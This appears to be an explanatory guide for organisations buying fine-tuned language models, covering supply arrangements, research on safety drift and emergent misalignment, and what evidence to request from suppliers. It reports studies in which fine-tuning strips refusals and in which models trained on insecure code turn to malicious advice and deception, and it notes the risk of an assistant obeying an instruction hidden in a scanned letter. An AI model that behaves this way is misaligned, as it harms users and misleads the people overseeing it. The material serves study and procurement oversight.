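# Evidence of alignment after fine-tuning: what deployers can ask of model suppliers and how to check it

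## Who supplies a fine-tuned model, and what counts as evidence of its alignment?

A large language model generates text, and its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Few organisations can afford to train one from nothing, so many buy a product that another company made by fine-tuning an existing model. *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), defines fine-tuning as further training on a smaller, tailored dataset. This teaches the model a particular job, but it can also change how safely and honestly the model behaves. Because of this change, known as safety drift, test results for the original model may not apply to the product.

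A model is aligned to the extent that it behaves as the people responsible for it intend, refusing harmful requests, reporting honestly and staying within its instructions. Buyers cannot see this by looking at the product, so they depend on an evidence file, the documents and data that the seller provides to support its claims.

### The parties

Up to five parties stand behind a fine-tuned model. The base-model developer trained the original and released it. "Base model" here means the model in the form its developer released, which usually includes training to follow instructions and to turn down dangerous requests; some researchers keep the term for the rawer model that exists before that stage. The supplier fine-tunes the base model and provides the result to others. A hosting company owns the machines on which the model runs. The deployer, perhaps a bank, a ministry or a hospital, puts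 it to use. An outside evaluator tests the model without having built it or bought it. (The EU AI Act gives "provider" and "deployer" narrower legal meanings.)

One company often fills several of these roles. Thomson Reuters, the legal and news information company, continues training an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) on its own data before several further stages of tuning, as Lorica (2026) reports in *What I learned from companies training their own models*. Together AI, a hosting company, offers in *Together Post-Training* to turn open models such as Qwen, GLM and Kimi into custom models that the customer owns. Tinker, a Thinking Machines Lab service described in *One Year of Tinker* (2026), handles the computing for customers who bring their own data and training code. When a supplier tunes Google's Gemini, Google is developer, trainer and host at once, and the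 supplier contributes little more than the data and the goal. A deployer may therefore have to ask one company what the training data contained and another which version is running today.

### How fine-tuning works

Google Cloud, Google's cloud-computing business, offers the three main fine-tuning methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the supplier collects hundreds or thousands of example inputs, each with the answer it wants, and training adjusts the model's weights to bring its answers closer to those examples. Preference tuning suits qualities, such as tone, that are hard to capture in a single right answer. According to Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models*, each example holds a prompt and two responses, one marked as better, and training makes the better kind more probable and the worse kind less so.

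Reinforcement learning doesn't require example answers. The model writes several responses to each prompt, a scoring rule called a reward function grades them, and training shifts the model towards the responses that scored well. On Google's service, grades run from −1 to 1, a supplier can combine up to 16 reward functions, and a few dozen prompts can be enough. A reward function may be a short program or another language model. A deployer who asks only for "the training data" would receive a list of prompts and miss the scoring rule, which had the most influence on the model's behaviour. For instance, a rule that rewards complete-looking reports gives the model no credit for admitting that information is missing.

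Google and Microsoft, in *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, both rely on low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on called an adapter. Suppose one layer stores its weights in a matrix *W* with *d* rows and *k* columns. LoRA learns two thin matrices, *B* (*d* × *r*) and *A* (*r* × *k*), and the tuned layer uses *W* + *BA* in place of *W*. For a 4,096 × 4,096 layer and an *r* of 16, the adapter holds 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% of the roughly 16.8 million in the layer itself. Training less than 1% of a model's weights typically brings large gains on the target task, according to *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026).

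An adapter works only with the base model it was trained on, so a test result always applies to the two together. A model can also be fine-tuned more than once. Google and Microsoft both let customers do this, and a supplier may start from a model that someone else has already altered.

### Three forms of supply

What a deployer can check depends first on who holds the weights.

| Form of supply | Who holds the weights | What the deployer can inspect | What stays out of reach |
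|---|---|---|---|
| Weights handed over | The deployer | The files themselves; the model's answers to any test, repeated as often as the deployer likes | How the supplier trained it, unless the supplier shares its records |
| Model hosted by the supplier | The supplier, often on a hosting company's machines | Answers that come back over the network, and the supplier's documents | The weights, the hidden settings, and any direct view of which model is answering |
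| Model tuned through a closed laboratory's service | The laboratory or its hosting partner | Answers over the network, and whatever the supplier shares about its data and training jobs | The weights, for deployer and supplier alike |

In the last arrangement, the supplier uploads its training examples through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another, and receives the name of a new model to call. Stanford HAI points out that the supplier changes the model without having access to its weights. It therefore cannot hand the weights over or let an outside evaluator examine them, but it can still share its training examples, its settings and the results of its own tests.

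The laboratory or host may hold evidence that the supplier lacks. When a customer pauses a training job on an OpenAI model, Microsoft runs safety evaluations before it makes the partly trained version available. However, the metrics Microsoft lists for customers to monitor all measure how well the model has learned its training task. A supplier may therefore truthfully write that its model "passed the platform's safety checks" without knowing what questions the model was asked or how it scored.

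### Which developers allow fine-tuning

Suppliers lost much of their ability to fine-tune closed models during 2026. OpenAI stopped accepting new fine-tuning customers on 7 May. Since 2 July it has accepted training jobs only from organisations that had used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and on 6 January 2027 it will stop accepting any through the self-serve platform. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. It will retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. A supplier whose product uses either one will have to rebuild it on another model, and the old evidence file will not cover the new version.

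Anthropic's models were never widely available for tuning. Its *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) announced tuning of one small model for customers of Bedrock, the model-hosting service of Amazon Web Services (AWS). Two years later, that was still the only Claude model listed in AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* shows that AWS barred new tuning jobs on Claude 3 Haiku from 10 March 2026 and withdrew the model on 10 September from the only region where customers could tune it. Meta's Llama models on the fine-tuning list have also been withdrawn or closed to new tuning jobs, which leaves Amazon's own models, chiefly the Nova family. For reward-based tuning, AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* adds two open-weight models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B.

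Google is the main exception among the closed laboratories. It still offers all three methods for Gemini, and Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* names two fairly recent models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Flash-Lite. A host's offering can also differ from the developer's. In May 2026 Microsoft was offering fine-tuning of several OpenAI models, with GPT-5 in a private preview, and it planned to keep fine-tuned GPT-4o running until 31 March 2027, almost eleven weeks after OpenAI's own shutdown. Describing a product as "built on GPT-4o" is therefore incomplete without naming the host, which decides how long the product will last.

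A supplier can fine-tune an open-weight model without a tuning service, though the licence may set conditions. In a November 2025 comparison of eight developers by the Future of Life Institute, an AI-risk non-profit, Meta, DeepSeek and Z.ai had released the weights of their leading models, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Alibaba had released those of lesser models, and Anthropic had released none. Amazon has since announced an open-weight model called Ergo, as クラウド Watch reported in *AWSの「re:Invent 2026」が開幕* (2026). None of the released models in the comparison had tamper-resistant safeguards, which are built to survive further training, so a supplier can train away the safety behaviour, on purpose or by accident. One advantage of open weights for the deployer is that the supplier holds the model and can, if it agrees to, let somebody else examine it.

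### What an alignment evaluation measures

Fine-tuning services mostly report how well the model has learned its task. Microsoft's dashboard, for example, tracks token accuracy, the share of words or word fragments in the reference answers that the model predicted correctly. If the model gets five of six right, it scores 0.83. A supplier needs this number to know whether training worked, but it compares the model with the supplier's own examples, so it doesn't measure how the model responds to a request unlike any of them.

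An alignment evaluation starts from situations in which the model might misbehave. The tester sends prompts designed to bring out the unwanted behaviour, and a person or a second model judges each reply. The test protocol is everything another tester would need to repeat the evaluation: the prompts, the settings, the scoring method, the number of trials and the system prompt (the standing instruction the model receives before every conversation).

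Vishnubhotla and colleagues, at Canada's National Research Council, measured both task accuracy and safety in four small open-weight models that they fine-tuned on harmless material such as school mathematics and reading questions. To measure safety, they sent each model 1,840 unsafe requests from four public collections and used a judge model, Llama Guard 3, to flag harmful replies. Task accuracy rose in nearly every case. The share of harmful replies rose on average for the smallest model, ended about where it began for the two largest, and fell for the fourth, which had started out badly. These models had between one and eight billion weights, far fewer than the leading systems, so the pattern may not carry over to larger ones. The results still show that a supplier cannot infer safety from accuracy, even when the training data is harmless.

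The team also compared two ways of scoring replies, and the results differed. One judge model scored whether the reply complied with the unsafe request, and the other scored whether the reply was harmful. A reply that engages with a dangerous question only to explain the danger can fail the first standard and pass the second. A claim such as "95% safe" therefore means little unless the supplier says which standard the judge applied.

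### A hospital buys an assistant

A hypothetical hospital group wants to buy software that drafts discharge summaries, the documents that tell a patient's own doctor what happened in hospital and which medicines to continue. A vendor has fine-tuned an open-weight model on several thousand past records, each paired with a summary written by a clinician. This supervised tuning is a reasonable choice, since Google Cloud recommends it for summaries in a fixed format that is hard to describe in a prompt. The vendor runs the model on rented cloud servers, and the hospitals send records to it over the network. A doctor reads and signs every draft.

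The vendor's evidence file contains two figures. Clinicians rated 94% of the drafts acceptable, and the model refused 98% of the harmful requests in a public safety test. The first figure measures task performance. The second is the vendor's evidence of alignment, and it combines four claims, any of which can be false even if the other three are true: that the vendor tested this model, that it followed this protocol, that the test gave this result, and that the result predicts how the model will behave in these hospitals.

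The model a supplier tested may not be the one it shipped. A training run produces a series of checkpoints, which are sets of weights saved during training. Microsoft's service saves one after each full pass through the training data and lets the customer choose from the latest three. In the Canadian experiments, safety generally worsened over the first two passes and recovered later, so neighbouring checkpoints from the same run can behave differently. The hospital's vendor may have tested the base model or an early checkpoint, then shipped a later one because its summaries read better.

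An evaluation of the right checkpoint can still use the wrong settings. Microsoft warns that a tuned chat model may not perform as expected if its system prompt differs from the one used in training. For supervised tuning of Gemini models that reason before they answer, Google suggests turning reasoning off or down to its lowest setting. If a vendor tests with one system prompt and full reasoning, then serves the hospitals with a different prompt and no reasoning, it has tested a configuration the hospitals don't use.

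A test can also be run faithfully and still give a wrong number. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained a model on multiple-choice questions, it began to answer dangerous requests with a single letter. Llama Guard marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe, which made the model look worse than it was. The hospital has no assurance that the judge that produced its 98% figure erred in the same direction, or that anyone at the vendor read a sample of the replies.

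Finally, even if the number is right, it doesn't measure what the hospital is worried about. Public safety tests include requests for things like malware and hate speech, which doctors writing discharge summaries seldom make. The hospital is worried that the assistant may supply a plausible dose for a blood thinner when the record gives none, pick one of two conflicting medication lists without saying so, or obey a sentence in a scanned letter that reads like an instruction. A model could refuse every request for malware and still do all of these things. To find out whether it does, someone has to give the assistant records with such faults in them and read the drafts.

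## Why do the original model's test results not carry over?

In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when the training data contains nothing harmful. After they fine-tuned a leading model on a standard collection of instructions and answers, it complied with more harmful requests. Other researchers have since reproduced the effect in several families of open-weight models, as Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) recount in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*.

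Safety assessments usually stop at the base model, on the assumption that its behaviour survives later training. Khan, Winecoff and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption on 100 models in *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning*. Their sample included widely used medical and legal models, open models adapted under controlled conditions, and the originals. Harmless fine-tuning caused large changes in measured safety, and models often improved on some tests while getting worse on others. A supplier can therefore report a real improvement on one test when the same model has become less safe by another.

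### The spread across models and subjects

Seth and colleagues at Lexsi Labs ran a more controlled comparison. They fine-tuned four small open-weight models on up to five kinds of harmless data, using one pass of LoRA training and the same recipe for all 16 combinations of model and data. They then compared how often each model refused harmful requests before and after tuning, averaged over seven benchmarks (standard public test sets). The refusal rate fell in 15 of the 16 combinations and did not change in the other. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

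| Original model | Refusal rate before tuning | Mathematics | Code | General instructions | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | not tested | not tested |

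The code column shows that the subject of the training data is a poor guide to how much safety a model will lose. Training on code cut Llama-3.2-3B's refusal rate for harmful requests from 78% to 14% but barely changed Qwen3-4B's. Training on mathematics lowered no model's rate by more than six points. However, *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) cites earlier work by He and colleagues, who concluded that training examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats tend to do the most damage. A deployer would be unwise to treat mathematics, or any other subject, as safe.

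These figures come from single runs of one training recipe on models of up to eight billion weights. A refusal rate is a partial measure, because a model that refused everything would score perfectly. Results also varied across the seven benchmarks. After medical training, Llama-3.1-8B refused 79.5% of requests on one and 22.1% on another.

The training method matters as much as the data. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, trained two models on harmless general instructions and measured the share of harmful requests that the models then answered unsafely. They compared full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights, with LoRA adapters.

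| Unsafe answers | Before tuning | Full, 100 examples | Full, 5,000 examples | Adapter, 100 examples | Adapter, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 4.5% | 9.1% |

With full fine-tuning, 100 harmless examples were enough to break both models' refusals. Qwen's score on a broad knowledge test fell by less than five points, so a supplier watching only general ability might have missed the change. The adapters gave much better protection, and after 100 examples both models were slightly safer than the originals. After 5,000 examples, though, the Llama adapter produced unsafe answers to almost half the requests, while the Qwen adapter's results had barely changed. A supplier's statement that it trained only a small adapter is therefore relevant, but not enough to show that the model is still safe.

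### Languages, tools and professional work

Testing a fine-tuned model only in English can miss damage that appears in other languages. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) used a language model to help write 1,000 harmless training examples, then translated them into eight other languages, including Chinese, Hindi, Irish and Tagalog. They fine-tuned six small models several times on each version, which gave them 357 models to compare, including the originals. They tested every model on 440 harmful requests in English, and tested those fine-tuned in another language on the same requests in that language too.

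The results differed by model as well as by language. Gemma-3-1B often complied with twice as many harmful requests after training. The larger Gemma-3-4B generally complied with fewer harmful requests in English after training in another language, but the version trained on Portuguese complied with four times as many in Portuguese. That rise began from a low level, since models usually comply less in languages other than English. Even so, a supplier that tested only in English would have seen an improvement, although the model had become less safe for Portuguese-speaking users. Changes in general ability were not consistently related to changes in safety, as Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found.

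The stakes are higher when the model is an agent, meaning it takes actions such as browsing websites or running code. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports experiments with harmless training data for web navigation and programming. After training on the programming data, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded 33% more on a benchmark of ordinary tasks. On a benchmark of harmful coding tasks, its completion rate rose by 28% and its refusal rate fell by 17%. Gemini 2.0 Flash is now an old model, but the experiment shows that safety drift can also affect closed models tuned through a laboratory's own service.

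Fine-tuning can change more than refusals. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) compares Qwen3-8B with a version fine-tuned on medical texts. The medical version did worse on all six safety measures, which included handling irrelevant detail, keeping events in order and treating demographic groups alike. It performed worst with contradictions. When testers added contradictory material to the patient's story in 28 cases it had first judged correctly, it reversed its judgement in 14. This evidence comes from one pair of models and a small number of cases, but the fault is similar to the one the hospital is worried about with conflicting medication lists.

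Seth and colleagues describe a similar gap in finance. They fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions to assist with credit risk. Its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell by only four points, from 91.5% to 87.5%. But it refused none of their adversarial prompts about fair lending, and 95.8% of its answers justified decisions by protected attributes such as sex or religion. The original model already did so in 66.7% of its answers. The fair-lending percentages are all multiples of 1/24, so that test probably used only about two dozen prompts, but it still revealed a serious problem that the general benchmark had missed.

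Customer service is a less obviously dangerous field, but the drift there was severe. *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* reports that after models were trained on 5,000 real pairs of messages from a booking-support service, their average share of clear refusals to harmful requests fell from 42.6% to single digits. The worst results came from data that still contained customers' personal details. Removing those details is therefore worth doing for safety as well as privacy, although it didn't prevent the drift.

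Some suppliers add a guard model, a second model that screens requests or answers for danger. Fine-tuning the guard for a particular field can break it too. *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, by Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, demonstrates this on three purpose-built safety classifiers and finds that a guard can lose all its safety alignment even when its training data is entirely harmless. If a supplier has tuned both the assistant and its guard, published results for the original models don't describe either tuned model.

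### Why harmless training weakens safeguards

The best-supported explanation is that fine-tuning leaves the model's knowledge of what is harmful in place but weakens the link between that knowledge and refusal. A language model processes text through a series of layers, each passing its results, called activations, to the next. Guo and colleagues compared a model that reliably refused harmful prompts with the same model after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. They copied the last layer's activations from the first model into the fine-tuned one while both processed the same harmful prompt. This restored 96.9% of the first model's preference for words of refusal over words of compliance. Copying in the other direction removed the preference.

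A simpler intervention supports the same conclusion. When the team forced replies to begin with words such as "I'm sorry", the share of unsafe answers fell from 59.6% to 2.1% in one tuned model and from 85.7% to 34.9% in another. Those words don't indicate which requests are dangerous, so the models must still have had that information. *DataShield* (2026) supports this with measurements of activations, which showed that fine-tuned models still distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones but had become more inclined to comply. These experiments measure the effect of changing the model, so they are stronger evidence than a correlation. However, Guo and colleagues tested only models with seven or eight billion weights, and their copying experiment examined only the start of the reply.

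A different line of work asks how the weights move during training. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, first trained a copy of each model on unsafe answers, so that they knew where harmful training would take it. If *θ*₀ stands for the original weights and *θ*ₕ for those of the harmful copy, then *V* = *θ*ₕ − *θ*₀ is a "danger direction". They next trained the original on harmless data and, after each step *t*, calculated

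*p*(*t*) = (*θ*ₜ − *θ*₀) · *V* / ‖*V*‖,

which is the distance the weights have travelled in that direction. The distance grew throughout training in all three models and on both datasets they tried, while safety scores fell.

The relation is far from linear. In Qwen3-8B, the safety score fell only from 5 to 4 as the distance rose from 0 to about 6, then dropped below 1 with a little more movement. A supplier that tested midway through such a run would have missed most of the damage. The team also found that pushing a model's weights directly along the danger direction made it less safe, so the direction does affect safety. But steady drift can't fully explain the loss of safety, because in the experiments by Vishnubhotla and colleagues safety generally recovered in later passes through the data.

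Wang and colleagues used the same idea to score training examples by how strongly each would push the model's weights towards unsafe behaviour. They sorted harmless examples by score and trained a separate model on each of five groups of 1,000. For Qwen3-8B on one dataset, the model trained on the riskiest group gave unsafe answers to 71.3% of harmful requests, compared with 2.6% for the safest group. In 10 of 12 such comparisons, the share of unsafe answers fell at every step from the riskiest group to the safest. The choice of harmless examples therefore affects safety, even when no human reader could see anything wrong with them.

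It is less clear whether a supplier can avoid drift by choosing its data carefully. One theory is that drift comes from a small number of unusual examples whose effect on the weights conflicts with safety training. Guo and colleagues tested this by fully fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on the 100 examples with the least conflict. The model's answers were still unsafe 52.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% after training on 100 random examples. Wang and colleagues got much better results from selection, but they trained adapters and scored the examples differently. Careful selection reduces the risk and may nearly remove it under gentle training, but this isn't guaranteed.

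Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026) found in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* that safeguards weakened more when the fine-tuning data resembled the data the original developer had used for safety training. Low similarity between the two datasets reduced the harmfulness score by up to 10.33%. This may help explain why the same customer data affects two base models differently. The finding is of limited use to a deployer because the comparison requires the original safety data, which developers seldom publish, and the reported benefit is modest.

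### Emergent misalignment

The harmless data in these studies mostly made models more willing to comply with bad requests. Training on a narrow kind of bad data can also make a model misbehave when the request is innocent, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues first showed this in 2025, according to *Follow the Gradient* (2026). They fine-tuned models to write code with security holes for users who had not asked for insecure code. The resulting models also gave malicious advice and acted deceptively in conversations unrelated to programming.

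Control models trained on secure code did not change in this way, and neither did models trained on the same kind of insecure code when the prompts presented it as teaching material. Insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause the change. The models plausibly learned the apparent intention behind the answers, which was to harm a trusting user, and applied it to other subjects.

Later work has found the effect in many model families and sizes. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that even rank-1 adapters can produce it. A rank-1 adapter (*r* = 1) is the smallest that LoRA allows. For the 4,096 × 4,096 layer described earlier, it holds 8,192 numbers, about 0.05% as many as the layer itself. So even a small modification by a supplier can change a model's behaviour broadly.

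One explanation is that the model already contains something like a bad character, learned from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on narrow bad data brings it out. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tests this idea directly. Before any fine-tuning, the researchers located a small set of activation patterns shared by four unrelated kinds of bad data. Blocking those patterns throughout training cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned produced misalignment of up to 45.4%. Together, these results are good evidence that the patterns cause the behaviour in the model studied.

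In the same experiments, editing the weights after training left the bad disposition in place, so preventing it looks easier than repairing it. Misalignment also increased when the researchers spread a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects, so a supplier can't assume that the rest of a varied dataset will cancel out a few scattered bad examples.

Researchers still disagree about what causes the misalignment and how to measure it. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that it is broad but uneven, with some test questions drawing far worse answers than others. A model's activations before the narrow training partly predicted which questions would do so. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* adds that measured rates shift substantially when a different judge scores the same replies, and that common scoring methods can fail to distinguish misalignment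 from a general loss of ability. Its benchmark measures eight kinds of misbehaviour before and after tuning and pairs each harmful dataset with a matched harmless one.

For most deployers this problem is less likely than weakened refusals, because it starts from bad training data. But the supplier may not notice that the data is bad. A company that trains a coding assistant on years of its own software will include code with unlabelled security holes. It is unclear how often such accidental errors have the same effect as the data deliberately constructed for the experiments. A test made up of harmful requests would be a poor way to detect the problem, since the misbehaviour appears in answers to ordinary questions.

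### When safety improves, and when repairs work

Fine-tuning sometimes makes a model safer. It did so for the small adapters trained by Guo and colleagues, and most of the Qwen3-0.6B models in the nine-language study complied with fewer harmful requests after tuning. But some apparent improvements are signs of damage. The same Qwen model also complied with fewer harmless requests, and Hawkins and colleagues suspect that its general quality had declined. A deployer who sees more refusals should therefore ask whether the model still answers harmless requests.

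Suppliers can also try to repair the drift, and some methods work well on refusals. Guo and colleagues brought unsafe answers back to zero with only ten examples of safe behaviour after a 100-example fine-tuning run, and with 50 after a 5,000-example run. This fits their view that the model had kept the knowledge throughout. It also suggests that the repair may be narrow. Ten examples of refusal can get a model to refuse again, but there is no reason to expect them to teach the hospital's assistant to flag a missing dose.

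Seth and colleagues compared three broader approaches on the worst case in their table, a Llama-3.2-3B model that refused only 13.6% of harmful requests after training on code. Editing the finished weights, using the difference between a safety-trained copy and the original, took seconds and raised refusals to 68.0%. Repeating the fine-tuning with a safety constraint raised them to 89.0%, and further training that discouraged harmful answers raised them to 99.1%. The original model had refused 78.1%, so the last two repairs produced new models that behave differently from the original. These models might now refuse too many harmless requests, which the average refusal rate on harmful ones can't rule out.

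Several other repair methods, which constrain training, barely did better than ordinary fine-tuning and did not transfer between model families, with refusal rates of 22% or less. Another method showed no safety problem but reduced a model's score in school mathematics to zero. In a medical case study, editing the weights at full strength cut refusals to 13.5% and clinical accuracy to 20.7%. A gentler edit by another method raised refusals on one benchmark from 57.5% to 72.0% and kept clinical accuracy at the original level. The model had refused 87.0% before its medical training, so the gentler edit recovered about half of the loss.

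### Testing the delivered checkpoint

Current methods for predicting how a fine-tuned model will behave are only a partial substitute for testing it. The risk scores of Wang and colleagues, for example, require the weights, the training data and a deliberately harmful copy of the model, and anyone with that much access could test the fine-tuned model directly. Based on their own results, Seth and colleagues also recommend measuring the drift in each deployed checkpoint rather than inferring it from the subject of the training data.

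The base model's results are still useful for comparison with the fine-tuned model's. *Safety Drift in Human-Centered Coding Agents*, a position paper that reports no measurements, proposes testing coding agents' safety and tool use before and after customisation. It also proposes reporting each category of behaviour separately. This comparison shows what the supplier's training changed. In the lending case, it would show that most of the bias was there before fine-tuning, so undoing the supplier's work would not fix it.

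The test result from after fine-tuning matters more for the decision to deploy. A lender cannot use a model that cites religion in its decisions, no matter who is to blame. Likewise, the hospital needs its vendor's 98% refusal rate to come from tests of the checkpoint that will draft its summaries, run after the last round of training and any repair. If the vendor later retrains on new records, the hospital needs a new result, even if the training procedure stays the same.

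## What can a deployer reasonably ask for?

Most people who publish a fine-tuned model document nothing about its safety. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, collected 1,253 models that others had fine-tuned from Llama-3.2-1B, a small open-weight model from Meta. Only 60 of them (about 5%) came with a description of any safety aim or measure. A deployer will therefore usually have to ask for evidence, and needs to know which requests a supplier should be able to meet.

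### What suppliers publish now

The count comes from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing open-weight models, in January 2026. Most models there have a model card, a page where the publisher describes the model. Han and Takahashi searched the cards for words about fine-tuning or safety, such as "LoRA", "alignment" and "refusal", which left 521 cards. They then used a language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to judge separately whether each card documented the task, the training method, the training dataset, and any safety-related intention or measure. They did the same for versions of two larger models. The percentages are shares of all the versions they found.

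| Original model | Versions found | Cards with keywords | Method documented | Dataset documented | Safety documented | All four documented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1,253 | 521 | 436 | 148 | 60 (4.8%) | 24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3,353 | 2,322 | 2,085 | 815 | 324 (9.7%) | 213 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 132 | 114 | 105 | 57 | 12 (9.1%) | 4 |

The figure of 60 could be too low, because cards without the keywords never reached the judge, and the judge was a small model that may have misclassified some of the others. It could also be too high, because the safety question covers any intention. One of the models chosen for later testing has a "Yes" under safety even though its maker deliberately removed its refusals. The count also mixes products with experiments, since anyone can upload a model. A commercial supplier may hold far more information than it publishes, so the count is best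 treated as a measure of what a deployer will find without asking.

Popular models have fuller cards, but these are often no more useful. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in the same month. Almost all had a card, and 75% of the cards had some safety content. However, that figure comes from a keyword search that included words as general as "environment" and "availability". Many safety sections gave only a broad warning, such as that the model "may generate harmful content", and did not describe any testing. Among these 500 models, the number of downloads was unrelated to how much a card contained.

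Published test scores have similar gaps. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, the published record lacked at least one setting that another tester would need, such as the prompt wording or the limit on answer length. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported results. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold about half the time. A deployer that receives a score without its settings can't repeat the test, and usually has no second score to compare it with.

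### A test of reasonableness

No accepted standard defines what a deployer may fairly ask of a supplier. The test proposed here is new. A request is reasonable if it meets three conditions:

- the answer bears on the deployer's decision;
- the supplier already has the item or can produce it cheaply;
- the supplier can share it without exposing secrets.

A deployer can check whether a question is relevant by considering what it would do differently if the supplier's answer were bad. If a hospital would buy an assistant regardless of how it scored on malware requests, the hospital has no reason to ask for more malware tests.

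The cost of a request depends mostly on whether people have to do the work. The supplier already knows how it trained the model and has the model's replies from any test it ran. Running public tests on the original and the tuned model requires no further training. Han and Takahashi's suite has 12,538 prompts from 15 public benchmarks, a modest load for a company that already serves a model to customers. Having clinicians read thousands of drafts is expensive, and a deployer that wants this should expect to pay for it or supply the clinicians.

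Secrets include the supplier's own methods, personal details in its training records, and information that would help an attacker. The supplier can share many documents that contain secrets if it blacks out a few lines or the deployer signs a confidentiality agreement.

The last two conditions resemble limits that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set when they designed *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for AI developers. They wanted the standard to require little work beyond the evaluation itself and to keep proprietary methods and hazardous details out of public view. When they wrote example answers, they found that a few sentences were enough for many of the criteria.

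The US government sets similar limits on what it asks for as a buyer. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memo from the director of the White House budget office, tells federal agencies what to request when they buy language models. It covers factual accuracy and political neutrality rather than safety in general. It advises agencies to avoid, where practicable, requiring vendors to disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights. It also warns that vendors further from the original developer will usually have less information to give.

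Vought's minimum request is for an acceptable use policy, user guides, a way to report problems, and a model, system or data card. Agencies can ask for more if the planned use calls for it, including whether the vendor has fine-tuned somebody else's model. But a vendor could satisfy the minimum by forwarding the original developer's card, which describes a different model from the one it is selling. Requests about a fine-tuned product should therefore always cover the fine-tuning, however minor the use.

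### The evidence file, item by item

Nine items pass the three-part test in most purchases. The file should first identify the tested checkpoint by its name, version, the date the supplier saved it, and a file hash (a short fingerprint computed from the weights). If the product uses an adapter, the supplier should identify both the adapter and the model beneath it. A supplier that tuned a closed model has no weights to hash, but it can give the training job number and the name the laboratory assigned to the tuned model. The entry should also record the system prompt, the reasoning setting and any filters that were on during the test. Without these details, the deployer can't tell which product the rest of the file describes.

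The deployer can also ask which base model and training method the supplier used, to judge which published results make a fair comparison and how much drift to expect. The name of a model family isn't precise enough. Han and Takahashi's study included a version of Llama-3.2-1B whose maker had trained it on a content-safety dataset and said so on its card, yet it scored 14 points lower on safety than Meta's instruction-tuned model. In the layer the researchers measured, its weights differed from the instruction-tuned model's by 18.3%. Meta's raw version, which has had no safety training, differed by the same amount. The maker had probably started from the raw version, so the model had few safeguards to inherit. Another version, with no safety note on its card, scored six points higher than Meta's instruction-tuned model.

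In describing its method, the supplier should say whether it trained all the weights or an adapter, how many passes it made through the data, what any reward function rewarded, and whether it did any safety repair afterwards. Chae and colleagues would also have it name any other model that wrote training examples or graded answers. Training on another model's replies may pass on that model's refusal behavior, which a deployer could not tell from the name of the base model.

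A summary of the training data helps the deployer choose tests, because it can reveal risks such as those that come with unreviewed code. It should give the number of examples, their sources and languages, who or what wrote the answers, and how the supplier removed personal details. The deployer can't use it to predict how safe the model will be.

Results before and after fine-tuning show what the supplier's training changed, if both models were tested with the same prompts, settings and judge. The supplier should report each kind of behaviour separately, because an average can hide large changes. One cybersecurity model in Han and Takahashi's study scored 3.7 points higher than Meta's model on average across four areas. It gained 16 points for declining to help with cyberattacks and 10 for accepting harmless requests, but lost 10 on general knowledge and reasoning and two on safety. The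 two-point loss may be noise, since the study's three judge models often disagreed, but the larger changes are harder to dismiss.

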